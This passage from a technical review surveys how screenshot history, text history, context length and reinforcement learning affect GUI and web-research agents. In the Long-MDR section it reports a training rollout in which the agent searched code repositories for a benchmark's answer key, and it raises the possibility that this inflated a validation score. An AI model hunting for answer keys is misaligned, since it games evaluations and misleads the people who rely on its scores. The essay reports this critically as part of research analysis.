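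Showing the agent more full screenshots either didn't improve its scores or lowered them. More screenshots did raise scores on all three benchmarks when repeated content was removed, although removal lowered scores slightly when there were only three screenshots. Performance peaked at around seven screenshots with full images and levelled off at around eleven with repeated content removed. A second base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, also improved with removal, from 34.1% on OSWorld with three screenshots to 41.6% with nine.

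Repeated evaluations of the same model varied by only about one point, so the nine-point gap on OSWorld is not evaluation noise. Scores could vary more between training runs, but the researchers don't report that variation.

The full-image control may also be an imperfect comparison. Abaskohi and colleagues describe it as having the same training as REVISION, with removal switched off only when the agent runs. If so, the control was trained on incomplete screenshots but run on complete ones. This mismatch seems harmless at three and five screenshots, where the control scored within 0.2 points of OpenCUA-7B, an agent trained on full images. But there is no such comparison at nine screenshots, so the mismatch may have caused part of the drop there.

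### Why removal works in only one direction

Fewer tokens alone don't explain the gain. Abaskohi and colleagues also trained models that keep the current screenshot whole and remove repeated patches from earlier ones. These models' OSWorld scores fell as the history grew, from 31.4% with three screenshots to 29.6% with five and 27.8% with nine.

In principle, removing repeats from the earlier image preserves almost the same information as removing them from the later one, because everything that was visible at some point is still in one of the images. Suppose a dialog box opens over a spreadsheet. Removing repeats from the later image leaves the whole spreadsheet followed by the dialog box. Removing them from the earlier image leaves only the cells that the dialog box now covers, followed by the whole current screen.

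Abaskohi and colleagues think the difference comes from what the model learns during training. A model that sees the complete current screen can usually choose its next click without looking back, so it gets little practice in using the older fragments. When the current screen is incomplete, the model needs the earlier images at almost every step and constantly practices using them.

The order of the tokens may matter too, because a token can draw only on tokens before it. The patches of the dialog box come after the full spreadsheet and can use it as context. When removal runs in the other direction, the leftover cells come before the screen that would show where they belong. Token order can't be the whole explanation, though. The vision component processes each screenshot in full before any patches are removed, so the leftover patches already carry some information about their surroundings.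 The experiments don't separate the two explanations.

Success also depends on which patches are removed. With five screenshots on OSWorld, removing a random half of the patches lowered success from 32.3% to 27.8%. Comparing raw pixels left fewer tokens than REVISION did, but success was only 28.6%. Using OmniParser directly gave the best result, 35.2%, but added delay.

### Small gains after two or three screenshots

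Results from experiments with full images mostly match REVISION's control. Wang and colleagues, who recorded the AgentNet demonstrations, fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on 7,000 trajectories with one, three or five screenshots. OSWorld success rose substantially from one screenshot to three but only marginally from three to five. The two extra images added about 3,000 tokens and slowed learning, so the researchers chose three as the default.

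*Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (2026) finds a similar pattern without retraining the models. (A harness is the program that assembles a model's input and carries out its actions.) Qwen3.8 Flash Next's mean score was 76.85 with one screenshot, 84.92 with three, and about 82.5 with four, five or ten. Across eight models, going from five to ten screenshots changed the mean score by −0.94 to +1.88 points.

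Keeping every screenshot can also lower an agent's success rate. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) reports a test on 93 OSWorld tasks that involve several applications. Compared with keeping three screenshots, keeping only the latest lowered the success rate by 6.6 percentage points, and keeping all of them lowered it by 5.5. This evidence is weak because the differences amount to about six and five tasks, with one run per setting.

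In *CUA-Lite*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further and conclude that one screenshot does about as well as four. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on successful rollouts by GPT-5.5 and tested it on held-out tasks, always with the full text history. The table shows success rates for screenshots of the same size.

| | Desktop | Browser | Phone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning, no reasoning, 1 screenshot | 14.9% | 4.4% | 14.6% |
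| Before fine-tuning, no reasoning, 4 screenshots | 25.0% | 8.3% | 15.2% |
| Before fine-tuning, with reasoning, 1 screenshot | 22.6% | 14.8% | 13.9% |
| Before fine-tuning, with reasoning, 4 screenshots | 25.9% | 13.5% | 16.1% |
| After fine-tuning, with reasoning, 1 screenshot | 36.9% | 60.0% | 26.8% |
| After fine-tuning, with reasoning, 4 screenshots | 40.2% | 59.6% | 27.2% |

Their conclusion fits the browser and phone results after fine-tuning, but the desktop results less well. On desktop, the model scored 3.3 points higher with four screenshots after fine-tuning, and 10.1 points higher before fine-tuning when it didn't reason.

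The figure of four may also overstate how many screenshots the model had in view. Qwen3.5's standard harness drops the previous four screenshots when a fifth arrives, then starts again from the new one. If the experiment followed this rule, the model had about 2.5 screenshots in view on average.

Image resolution made a larger difference than the number of past screenshots. A single desktop screenshot at 1920 × 1080 pixels gave 44.8%, compared with 40.2% for four at 1280 × 720, even though the four contain about 1.8 times as many pixels in total. Shrinking images to fit hundreds of them into a long sequence, as Game-TARS does, could therefore do more harm than good for an agent that has to read small text.

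### Text history as a substitute for images

The text of earlier steps probably explains much of this flat pattern, because it can record what an old screenshot showed. Abaskohi and colleagues, *CUA-Lite* and *Harness Tax* all kept the full text history while they varied the number of screenshots, so their experiments measure only what screenshots add to that text.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied both in *SecAgent*. Their 3-billion-parameter phone agent keeps a short running summary of its actions, such as which labels it tapped and what it typed. They tested it on 390 recorded tasks in Chinese apps, averaging 6.6 steps each. A task counted as correct only if the agent got every action right.

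With no past steps in view, the agent got 36.2% of tasks right. Showing it one past step (the screenshot and action) raised this to 72.8%, while two steps gave 73.8% and five gave 74.1%. The first gain looks so large partly because mistakes compound over a task. Accuracy on single steps rose from 85.3% to 94.8%, and if steps were independent, those rates would give about 35% and 70% of 6.6-step tasks fully correct.

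The results without the summary are more informative:

| Past steps in view | With summary | Without summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 72.8% | 56.4% |
| 5 | 74.1% | 73.0% |

Showing an agent four more past steps improved its score by 16.6 points when it had no summary, but by only 1.3 points when it had one. The summary added an average of 68 tokens to the input, while the four extra steps added 1,336.

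Each extra step also added the text of its action, so the screenshots may not account for all of the 16.6 points. The tasks were short, and five past steps covered most of a typical task. Because the agent worked from recorded screens, its mistakes never changed what it saw next. Still, this is the most direct evidence that a little text can replace several screenshots.

The desktop results before fine-tuning in CUA-Lite suggest the same. Reasoning raised the score by 7.7 points with one screenshot but by only 0.9 with four. If the model's earlier thoughts stayed in the text history, they could have supplied information from the missing screenshots. Reasoning about the current screen could also explain part of the gain.

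More text isn't always better, though. Wang and colleagues gave a model that saw three screenshots either its past actions alone or its past actions and thoughts. Adding the thoughts didn't help, and the researchers suspect that errors in them distracted the model.

*ProSoftArena* (2026) tested GPT-5 in professional software with action histories of zero, one, three and five steps, and performance improved consistently as the history grew. Because the experiment varied the action history, it doesn't show what additional screenshots would do for an agent that already has all its past actions as text.

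### How a model combines old images and actions

Text and images also depend on each other inside the model. *HiconAgent* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied a phone agent based on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has 36 layers. The model processed the past two steps normally up to a certain layer, and the researchers then removed either the past images or the past actions from all later layers.

Removing the actions within the first 12 layers did much more damage than removing the images. After layer 24, removing either made almost no difference. The researchers conclude that the tokens of a past action collect relevant information from the screenshots, and that later layers read it from there.

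Past actions helped only a little without their screenshots. A click at certain coordinates, for example, carries little information without an image of the screen. Removing the images after the sixth layer lowered single-step success from 52.3% to 47.3%. An agent trained for this kind of removal reached 52.4% with about 29% less computation than the same-sized model that kept the images.

This lets a developer use past screenshots without passing them through the whole model. But Zhou and colleagues tested a history of only two steps, where each action's screenshot is close by. It is less clear whether a few action tokens could hold everything useful from a hundred screenshots, especially when a price in one of them becomes relevant only much later.

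### Task length, model size and training

Text history can't explain why REVISION's models kept improving, since they too had all their earlier thoughts and actions. The tasks alone can't explain it either, because the full-image control used the same tasks.

Longer tasks may still benefit more from extra screenshots. Going from three to nine screenshots with repeats removed added 13.7 points on WebTailBench, 7.9 on OSWorld and 6.4 on AgentNetBench, whose tasks average 22.4, 16.9 and 12.1 steps respectively. Three benchmarks are too few to establish a pattern, and AgentNetBench also differs in using recorded tasks.

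A long task doesn't necessarily require memory, as the inbox example showed. The large gain from the first past screenshot may have little to do with remembering facts, because the agent can compare the current screen with the previous one to see whether its last click worked. A screenshot from eight steps ago can't help with that. Storing information makes a clearer difference on tasks built to need memory. *MemGUI-Agent* (2026) reports that an agent able to store facts as text succeeded on 17.5% of these tasks at the first attempt, compared with 5% for a plain agent.

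Model size doesn't explain the disagreement either. Abaskohi and colleagues also ran other models on OSWorld with full images:

| Model | 1 screenshot | 3 screenshots | 5 screenshots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenCUA-7B | 26.0% | 32.2% | 32.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 27.1% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.9% | 34.8% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 31.0% | 38.6% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 41.0% | 42.4% | 42.5% |
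| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 23.5% | 24.2% | 24.6% |

Increasing the number of screenshots from three to five adds at most 0.6 points for any model in the table, large or small. The gain from one to three varies much more, though not with model size, and is 6.2 points for OpenCUA-7B and 0.7 for UI-TARS-72B-DPO. The table doesn't include the strongest closed models, which may behave differently.

Matching the training to the number of screenshots is a better candidate. OpenCUA's large gain, for instance, may partly reflect that its developers trained it with three screenshots, so it was less used to working with one. Abaskohi and colleagues tested the effect of a mismatch on OSWorld, with repeats removed in every case:

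| | Run with 3 screenshots | Run with 5 screenshots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with 3 screenshots | 30.5% | 29.1% |
| Trained with 5 screenshots | 29.4% | 34.0% |

Two extra screenshots helped only the model trained to use them. Experiments that add images without retraining the model, such as those in *Harness Tax for GUI Agents*, may therefore underestimate how much extra screenshots could help after training.

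But matched training alone isn't enough. Wang and colleagues trained with five screenshots and still gained little over three. REVISION's result most plausibly differs because it combined removing repeats with training on the incomplete screens, so the agent needed the history. This evidence comes from one research group and would be stronger with a control trained and tested on nine full images.

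### Choosing which screenshots to keep

Most of these experiments keep the latest screenshots, which are the most likely to repeat each other. *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* compares keeping the five latest screenshots with keeping the three latest plus two older ones, either the sixth and seventh most recent or the ninth and tenth. Mixing recent and older screenshots gave higher mean scores.

This fits the figures on redundancy. The fourth and fifth most recent screenshots often show the same window as the third, while one from ten steps ago is more likely to show something the agent has since closed. Most of the experiments count screenshots, which treats recent and older ones as equally useful.

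The best amount of history may also change from step to step. Zhou and colleagues had HiconAgent's base model attempt each training step eight times with zero, one and two past steps in view. The best length varied between steps, and for some, a shorter history gave clearly higher rewards. The researchers ignored differences in average reward below 0.05, but with only eight attempts, chance could easily produce larger ones, so some of the apparent differences in best length are probably noise.

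Another experiment varied the history length during reinforcement learning. Choosing among the three lengths at random lowered the single-step success rate from 51.0% to 50.5%. Starting with random choices and gradually shifting to mostly the longest history, two steps, raised it to 52.4%.

### Saturation at 23,000 tokens and training at 128,000

Abaskohi and colleagues report that performance stops improving at about 23,000 tokens across benchmarks, and that this plateau depends more on total context length than on the number of images. The figure is plausible for full images, because seven OSWorld screenshots with the accompanying text take roughly 20,000 tokens and nine take about 26,000.

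The figure doesn't fit their results with removal. With nine filtered OSWorld screenshots, each step used an average of only 10,241 tokens, including text. Performance levelled off at roughly eleven screenshots, which would use about 12,000 tokens at the same rate of growth. These averages include early steps, before the window is full, but correcting for this would not come close to doubling them. Something other than token count must also limit the gain, and the simplest possibility is that these tasks rarely need older screenshots.

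Adding more full screenshots stopped helping well before the input reached 32,768 tokens, the limit in Qwen2.5-VL's own training. On this evidence, developers have no reason to expect better performance on ordinary desktop tasks if they move to 128,000 tokens just by adding more full screenshots.

However, 23,000 tokens is not necessarily a fixed limit. Abaskohi and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on fairly short demonstrations, without first continuing their pretraining on longer sequences. MMProLong showed that this continued pretraining makes the same Qwen2.5-VL-7B much better at searching long documents. Nobody has repeated the screenshot experiment with a model trained this way, or on tasks where the agent needs a fact from a hundred screenshots ago.

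In Zhou and colleagues' CUA-Lite evaluations, the closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI kept all their screenshots, and Claude Opus 5 completed 78.7% of the OSWorld tasks tested. Strong agents can evidently do well with a full visual history, but without runs using fewer screenshots, these results can't show whether it helps.

Removing repeated content from screenshots could make 128,000-token training more useful. At OSWorld's average redundancy, each screenshot after the first would take about 1,213 tokens instead of 2,769, so a 128,000-token sequence would hold about 104 screenshots instead of 46, not counting text. A sequence that keeps its first screenshot would also suit prompt caching better than REVISION's moving window does. Whenever the oldest screenshot leaves that window, the next one must be restored in full, which changes the input from that point on.

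The longer sequence would also make the model depend on distant tokens much more often. If a toolbar stays the same throughout a task, its patches appear only in the first screenshot, and the agent may have to look back a hundred screenshots to click on one of its buttons. In an ordinary 128,000-token trajectory, the agent rarely has to look back that far because every new screenshot shows the toolbar again.

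## Reinforcement learning at 128k tokens and 75 tool calls

In reinforcement learning, an agent generates its own long sequences and usually learns only at the end of each one whether the attempt was good. Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, trained a multimodal research agent this way with up to 128k tokens and 75 tool calls per attempt. To their knowledge, nobody had done this before.

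The agent, also called Long-MDR, has 9 billion parameters and builds on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. It answers questions about pictures by searching the web for text and images, opening pages, and cropping pictures to look at details. It doesn't operate a desktop or a phone, so its training is better evidence about long multimodal trajectories than about controlling a screen.

### One reward for the whole attempt

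Long-MDR attempts each training question 16 times. A larger language model compares each final answer with the correct one and gives it a score from 0 to 1. Adjustments of 0.1 discourage habits such as repeating a search, and the result is the reward for the whole rollout. The training algorithm then computes the rollout's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the other rollouts for the same question:

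Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (G − 1)

Here G is the number of rollouts. Because each rollout is left out of its own average, this is called the leave-one-out method. With four rollouts instead of 16, the numbers might look like this:

| Rollout | Reward | Average of the other three | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.0 | 0.17 | +0.83 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.33 | +0.17 |
| C | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
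| D | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

Training makes everything the agent wrote in rollout A more likely and everything it wrote in C and D less likely. If the agent found the right web page on the 12th call of rollout C and misread it on the 60th, the good search gets the same −0.50 as the misreading. Over many rollouts, useful actions should appear more often in good attempts than in bad ones, so training should make them more likely overall, but this takes more rollouts when more actions share a single number.

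Tai and colleagues published a rollout in which the agent used all 75 calls. The question was how many red life rings hang beside a certain hotel's pool in a sunset photograph. The agent spent much of the attempt guessing about the people in the picture, and it made an identical crop at calls 17 and 71. At call 30, a search returned a page about BrowseComp-V3, a benchmark of hard questions about images. The agent then searched code and data repositories for the question and its answer. It found the hotel only in the last two calls, and answered correctly. If that answer earned more than the average of the other 15 rollouts, training encouraged all 75 calls, including the ones spent looking for the benchmark's answer.

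Many popular algorithms, such as GRPO, also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. Tai and colleagues avoid this because their judge's scores vary slightly from one reading to the next. With two rollouts that score 0.80 and 0.78, the leave-one-out advantages are only ±0.02. Dividing by the standard deviation would turn them into ±1, the same as for scores of 0.80 and 0.30.

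A longer task also makes it more likely that a group of rollouts provides no training signal. Suppose the agent makes 16 attempts at a question that requires ten findings in a row, and gets each finding right 80% of the time. It succeeds in 11% of attempts, and 16% of groups contain only failures. With 25 findings, it succeeds in 0.4% of attempts, and 94% of groups contain only failures. If all 16 failures score zero, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. Partial credit from the judge helps only when the final answer is partly right.

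### Teacher feedback for the first five steps

Before reinforcement learning, Tai and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 27,000 demonstrations. Its research was still unreliable, so for the first five training steps they added feedback from a larger teacher model, Qwen3.8-27B. The agent still generates its own rollouts. The teacher computes the probability it would have given each token, and training favours tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the agent did.

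For example, the agent may have given a search term a probability of 50% where the teacher would have given it 10%. The natural logarithm of 50/10 is 1.61, so in a rollout with no reward the token gets a teacher advantage of −1.61. A reward of 0.6 reduces the penalty by 60%, to −0.64, and fully correct rollouts get no teacher feedback. This feedback gives the agent information about individual decisions, which the final reward can't do, but the teacher's part of the loss has a weight of only 0.05.

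In a preliminary experiment, an agent given ten steps of teacher feedback scored higher than one without it at both validation checkpoints, but its score fell between the two checkpoints even as it grew more similar to the teacher. Tai and colleagues therefore turned the feedback off after five steps in the main run.

### Raising the limit from 25 to 75 calls

The main run allowed 25 tool calls per rollout in steps 1 to 5, 50 in steps 6 to 15, and 75 in steps 16 to 25. The limit started low because a weak agent often loses track early, and every call after that takes time and adds tokens to a failed rollout without making the reward more informative.

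Starting with shorter tasks could help, as the example with chains of findings shows. If training on short tasks raises the success rate of each finding from 80% to 95%, the chance of completing a 25-finding task rises from 0.4% to 28%. Groups of rollouts then usually contain both successes and failures. *h1* (2025), which trains language models on chains of school mathematics problems, finds in a theoretical analysis that lengthening the chains in stages can reduce training time from exponential to polynomial in the chain length.

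Tai and colleagues support their schedule with a contrasting run, in which the agent had teacher feedback and a limit of 75 calls from the start. Its early validation scores were close to those of the preliminary run with 25 calls, so the higher limit brought little early benefit. Its scores then declined with further training.

The decline is weak evidence against starting with a limit of 75 calls, though. The preliminary run declined in the same way with a limit of 25, and in both runs the agent moved closer to the teacher as its scores fell. Too much teacher feedback could explain both declines. Testing the schedule itself would require a run with a 75-call limit throughout and teacher feedback for only the first five steps.

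Other groups also extend the horizon in stages. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) gradually increases the number of interactions to keep training stable. *KLong* (2026) instead raises the time limit, because a complete task can take more than 12 hours, which makes ordinary reinforcement learning on whole tasks impractical.

Some evidence suggests that longer rollouts are worth reaching eventually. *From Player to Master* (2026) trains memory models, which keep notes to guide a game-playing agent, on rollouts of either two or five turns. Training on five turns led to better play over many rounds, and the lead grew as evidence accumulated. This result shows a direct benefit for memory, but at a scale far below 75 tool calls.

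### Rolling back after entropy collapse

Entropy measures how widely an agent spreads its probability over possible actions. For a choice between two searches, it is 0.69 if both are equally likely and 0.06 if one has a probability of 99%. Entropy normally declines somewhat as an agent learns what works. Entropy collapse is a sharp decline that comes while the agent could still improve.

Collapse is especially harmful in long rollouts because early choices determine much of what follows. If the agent always starts with the same wrong guess about who is in a picture, all 16 rollouts pursue the same wrong lead. They also tend to get the same reward, so the leave-one-out method has almost no differences in reward to compare.

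Tai and colleagues look for a sharp drop in entropy while answer scores are no longer rising, and act only if the pattern persists over several checks. When this happened in the main run, they returned to the checkpoint from step 20, gave the agent a larger bonus for varied actions, and lowered the learning rate by a quarter. Entropy recovered, and validation scores rose above those of the original continuation.

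The original continuation is a useful control, but the restart changed both the bonus and the learning rate, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered. The resumed agent's score also comes from a test that allowed 75 tool calls, and the researchers don't give the limit for the agent it replaced.

Tai and colleagues rejected a constant bonus because early training already involves plenty of exploration, and more would interfere with learning from the first successes. *EPO* (2025) describes a similar conflict within a single rollout. An agent should explore in its early turns and commit in its later ones, but the same parameters control both, so a general bonus can't adjust them separately. When the reward comes only at the end, this can cause large swings in entropy that destabilise training.

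### Scores, tool calls and rollout time

The published results come from test runs with at most 50 tool calls. Long-MDR ranked first on five of six benchmarks among the compared agents with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The comparison includes DeepVoyager-VL, an 8-billion-parameter agent trained on synthetic demonstrations without reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | DeepVoyager-VL | Long-MDR |
| --- | --- | --- |
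| MMSearch | 72.7% | 74.3% |
| SimpleVQA | 76.3% | 79.3% |
| LiveVQA | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| BrowseComp-VL | 58.4% | 59.1% |
| BrowseComp-V3 | 32.3% | 35.7% |
| VisBrowse | 47.3% | 49.6% |

Long-MDR leads by 0.4 to 3.4 points. These results don't show how much the reinforcement learning added, because the two agents have different base models and demonstrations, and the comparison doesn't include Long-MDR before reinforcement learning.

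Long-MDR scored 42.3% on BrowseComp-V3 with 75 tool calls, 6.6 points above the published 35.7% with 50. Some of this gain probably comes from questions that take longer to research. But Tai and colleagues mention blocking benchmark repositories and public answer pages only for the formal evaluation, which used 50 calls. If the 75-call validation left those pages open, an agent that had looked for answer keys during training might have found some there.

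On average, the agent used far fewer calls than it was allowed. The mean rose from 14.3 calls in steps 1 to 5 to 21.7 in steps 21 to 25, while the limit tripled from 25 to 75. The later mean was still below the original limit, although some rollouts used all 75 calls. Failed attempts used more calls than successful ones at every step. Hard questions both take longer and fail more often, so this difference doesn't show that extra calls did harm.

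Each training step required 512 rollouts, from 32 questions with 16 attempts each. Generating them took an average of 14.8 minutes per step during the five-step warmup and 25.3 minutes afterwards, with a peak of 36.2 minutes at step 17, just after the tool-call limit had risen to 75. Generating the rollouts for all 25 steps took about 9.7 hours on 16 GPUs, or roughly 155 GPU-hours, and yielded 12,800 final rewards. The GPU-hour figure excludes parameter updates, any separate hardware for the judge and teacher, and the steps that the rollback discarded.

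Long-MDR used the same 128k-token limit throughout, so these results can't be used to measure the limit's effect. The agent may rarely have needed that many tokens. Its fine-tuning demonstrations averaged about 11,000 tokens (about 300 million in total) and 25 useful rounds of tool use. At that rate, 75 rounds would take about 33,000 tokens. Rollouts during reinforcement learning may well have been longer, but Tai and colleagues don't report how many came near 128k. A better test would compare agents trained with different token limits, but so far those experiments have used text agents.

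### Software agents at 65k and then 131k tokens

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-72B to fix bugs in real software projects. The agent reads and edits files, runs commands, and submits a patch. The reward depends mainly on whether the project's tests pass. The researchers first fine-tuned the agent on its own successful attempts, then trained it with reinforcement learning in two stages, at 65k and then 131k tokens. They took the training tasks from a collection called SWE-rebench and kept its May and June tasks for testing. The margins are standard errors over ten runs.

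| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, May | SWE-rebench, June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After fine-tuning | 20.5% ± 0.4 | 22.5% ± 1.2 | 21.0% ± 1.5 |
| After the 65k stage | 35.7% ± 0.3 | 36.5% ± 1.6 | 31.2% ± 0.8 |
| After the 131k stage | 39.0% ± 0.5 | 35.0% ± 1.5 | 31.7% ± 1.3 |

The second stage added 3.3 points on SWE-bench Verified, well outside the margins of error. On SWE-rebench, the score fell slightly for the May tasks and rose slightly for the June ones, and either change could be due to chance. Most of the agent's improvement had already come at 65k tokens.

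Golubev and colleagues tested the first-stage agent with a 65k window and the second-stage agent with a 131k window, so even the 3.3 points don't isolate the effect of training on longer sequences. The first agent might have solved some of the additional tasks with the larger window, but nobody tested that.

The second stage also had harder tasks and larger batches, and it raised the maximum number of turns from 40 to 80. Raising the maximum reduced the penalty for an attempt of a given length, because the penalty starts after ten turns and grows linearly up to the maximum. A successful attempt of 40 turns lost a full point and earned nothing in the first stage, but lost 0.43 points and earned 0.57 in the second. This is one likely reason the average attempt got longer in the second stage.

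Golubev and colleagues also describe a problem with discarding rollouts that exceed the token limit, which is a common way to reduce noise. In their experience, the agent was often stuck in a loop in these rollouts, so discarding them meant that training never penalised looping, which could then become more frequent. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), on a text-based research agent from Alibaba, recommends nearly the opposite. The agent's developers excluded some failed rollouts from the loss, including ones that reached the length limit before giving an answer, because training on all the failures could make the policy collapse. The choice matters more with a small context window, since more rollouts reach the limit.

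### Research agents with limits from 32k to 327k tokens

Alibaba also compared reinforcement learning with limits of 32k, 48k and 64k tokens. The agent with the 64k limit earned the highest training reward and the one with the 32k limit the lowest. But Alibaba used the 64k agent to select moderately difficult training questions for all three, and some needed more than 32k tokens to solve. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* acknowledges that this selection would produce such a ranking. It gives no benchmark scores for the three agents.

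During training, responses grew longer with a 64k-token limit, stayed about the same length at 48k, and became shorter at 32k. An agent that gets no reward when it runs out of room has a reason to search with fewer tokens, so a tight limit can make it more efficient as well as reduce what it can achieve. The developers nevertheless consider even 128k tokens too few for the most complex tasks.

The numbers in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* are more useful because Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested the same 36-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning at two window lengths. Both versions kept their full history. BrowseComp-Plus pairs BrowseComp questions with a fixed collection of documents.

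| | BrowseComp-Plus, before | BrowseComp-Plus, after | SWE-bench Verified, before | SWE-bench Verified, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32K window | 28.6% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 48.0% |
| 327K window | 47.8% | 54.0% | 55.2% | 57.4% |

Before training, the longer window raised the agent's score on BrowseComp-Plus by 19.2 points. Reinforcement learning then added 16.0 points to the short-window agent's score but only 6.2 to the long-window agent's, which halved the gap. The short-window agent also gained more on SWE-bench Verified. The longer window clearly helped, but these results aren't evidence that an agent learns more from reinforcement learning on longer sequences.

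The comparison lacks a test of the 32K-trained agent with a 327K window. If that agent matched the one trained at 327K, developers could skip the long rollouts. The BrowseComp-Plus test has only 150 questions, so the 6.2 points amount to about nine questions. Sun and colleagues were mainly interested in a third agent, which replaces finished subtasks with summaries. Using a 32K window, it beat both of the others.

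Nong, Wen and Liu (2026) report the closest comparison at 128K in *LexiHorizon*. They trained text-based search agents from Qwen3.5-9B, the same base model as Long-MDR. Two of the runs differed only in their token limit, and both agents kept all their own thoughts and tool calls but only the five latest search results or pages. A third agent had the larger limit and kept everything.

| | xbench-DeepSearch | WebWalkerQA | BrowseComp-ZH | Valid answers |
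| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 51.1% | 32.0% | 36.4% | 87.6% |
| 64K, five latest results | 22.8% | 15.6% | 12.8% | 67.0% |
| 128K, five latest results | 59.8% | 35.9% | 38.5% | 99.9% |
| 128K, all results | 49.6% | 30.0% | 31.6% | 96.0% |

The agent trained with a 128K limit had scores more than twice as high as the one trained with a 64K limit, but the 64K run had collapsed. Many of its rollouts hit the limit, and then both the reward and the entropy fell almost to zero. The resulting agent scored far below the model it started from. This comparison shows that too small a limit can ruin training, but we can't use it to predict how much a stable run would gain from more tokens.

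The 128K agent also never had to use 128K tokens at once, because the limit in Nong and colleagues' formula applies to the complete history, including results the agent can no longer see. With the old results removed, its context averaged 19,303 tokens at the end of a task, and 95% of tasks ended with fewer than about 28,400. The larger limit let the agent keep searching, for an average of 54.9 tool calls per question.

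The agent that kept all its results had a long context, close to 121,000 tokens at the 95th percentile, but made only 29.5 tool calls on average. Its reward hardly rose during training, and its scores on all three benchmarks were slightly lower than before reinforcement learning. Training this small model with full histories of up to 128K tokens was not enough to make those histories useful.

Fine-tuning on recordings may be less sensitive to the length limit than reinforcement learning is. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) found no significant benefit from doubling the training window of an 8-billion-parameter terminal agent to 65,536 tokens, since most good demonstrations already fit in 32,768 and the longer ones tended to be noisy. A short window there cuts off the end of a few recordings, but in reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer,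 a rollout that runs out of room before answering may earn nothing, even if every search was sensible.

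## Comparisons with agents that shorten or store their history

In Nong and colleagues' experiment, the best agent saw only its five latest search results, and Sun and colleagues' best agent replaced finished subtasks with summaries. Neither had a long history in context at once. Many developers of screen agents also focus on choosing what stays in the context. An agent can then work for hundreds of steps while seeing only a few screenshots at a time, but it either loses whatever leaves the context or has to find it again.

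### How Qwen-CUA folds its screenshots

*Qwen-CUA* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a desktop agent from Alibaba's Qwen team and the research group XLANG Lab. The model has 397 billion parameters, uses 17 billion of them for each token, and sees the computer only through screenshots. Its context holds at most 20 screenshots. When the 21st arrives, the program that assembles the context replaces the ten oldest with a short text placeholder. The agent's thoughts and actions all stay in the context as text, including those from steps whose screenshots were replaced.

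| Step | Screenshots folded | Screenshots in view | Number in view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 | none | 1–19 | 19 |
| 20 | none | 1–20 | 20 |
| 21 | 1–10 | 11–21 | 11 |
| 22 | 1–10 | 11–22 | 12 |
| 30 | 1–10 | 11–30 | 20 |
| 31 | 1–20 | 21–31 | 11 |
| 32 | 1–20 | 21–32 | 12 |

The context gains one screenshot per step between steps 22 and 30. Once folding has begun, the agent has an average of 15.5 screenshots in view, and how far back it can see depends on where it is in the cycle. At step 30 it can still see the screen from 19 steps earlier, but at step 31 it can see back only ten steps, whether or not it still needs the older screens.

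Folding ten screenshots at a time saves compute through prompt caching. After the fold at step 21, the context changes only at its end until step 31, when the model reprocesses everything from the 11th screenshot on. With the earlier example's 2,769 tokens per screenshot and 100 tokens of text per step, that is about 32,500 tokens. Each of the next nine steps adds 2,869, for a total of about 58,000 over the ten steps. A window that always showed the latest 20 screenshots would drop one at every step, so the model would reprocess about 57,000 tokens each time, or roughly ten times as many over the same ten steps. *Qwen-CUA* mentions better cache reuse as a benefit but reports no measured saving.

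Folding doesn't limit the text. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long desktop workflows, the agent takes an average of 219 steps per task and writes about 245,000 tokens. If all of that stays in the context, the text eventually takes up far more room than the 20 screenshots.

### Slicing an episode for reinforcement learning

The researchers use the same folding in reinforcement learning. They move the folding boundary through a finished episode ten steps at a time and make a separate training sample, called a slice, at each position. In a 40-step episode, one slice might contain the first 20 screenshots, while a later one replaces those with placeholders and contains the screenshots from steps 21 to 40. Every slice begins with the task instruction. The loss covers only the thoughts and actions in the slice's active part, and the folded steps serve as context.

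Each slice receives the full final reward of its episode. Slicing trains the model to act late in a task with a folded history, but the reward, like Long-MDR's single reward, doesn't indicate which step mattered. Long episodes produce more slices, but the training objective divides by the number of tokens the agent wrote in the episode, so a long episode doesn't count for more than a short one.

In Qwen-CUA, a slice can have up to 144K tokens and an episode up to 100 steps. Its training window is therefore larger than that of Game-TARS, though the model sees far fewer images. Twenty OSWorld screenshots would take about 55,000 tokens, leaving about 89,000 for text. The design is an alternative to a long visual history, but it still depends on training with long sequences.

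*Qwen-CUA* reports no ablation of visual history, such as a version with fewer screenshots, more screenshots or no folding. It reports that the agent scored 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, compared with 73.3% for the general model Qwen3.7. But the agent took an average of 14.2 steps on these tasks, and folding starts at step 21, so folding probably never happened in most of them.

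The long tasks in OSWorld 2.0 require an agent to fold its history about 20 times in a run of average length. Qwen-CUA completed 18.5% of them, compared with 2.5% for Qwen3.7. Qwen-CUA also had about 40,000 practice tasks with automatic checks, new human demonstrations and several rounds of training, any of which could explain the gain. Reinforcement learning raised the score on held-out tasks from 0.734 to 0.770. A full training run took about five days on 512 GPUs, so a second run that handled history differently would be expensive.

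### The same folding in training and in use

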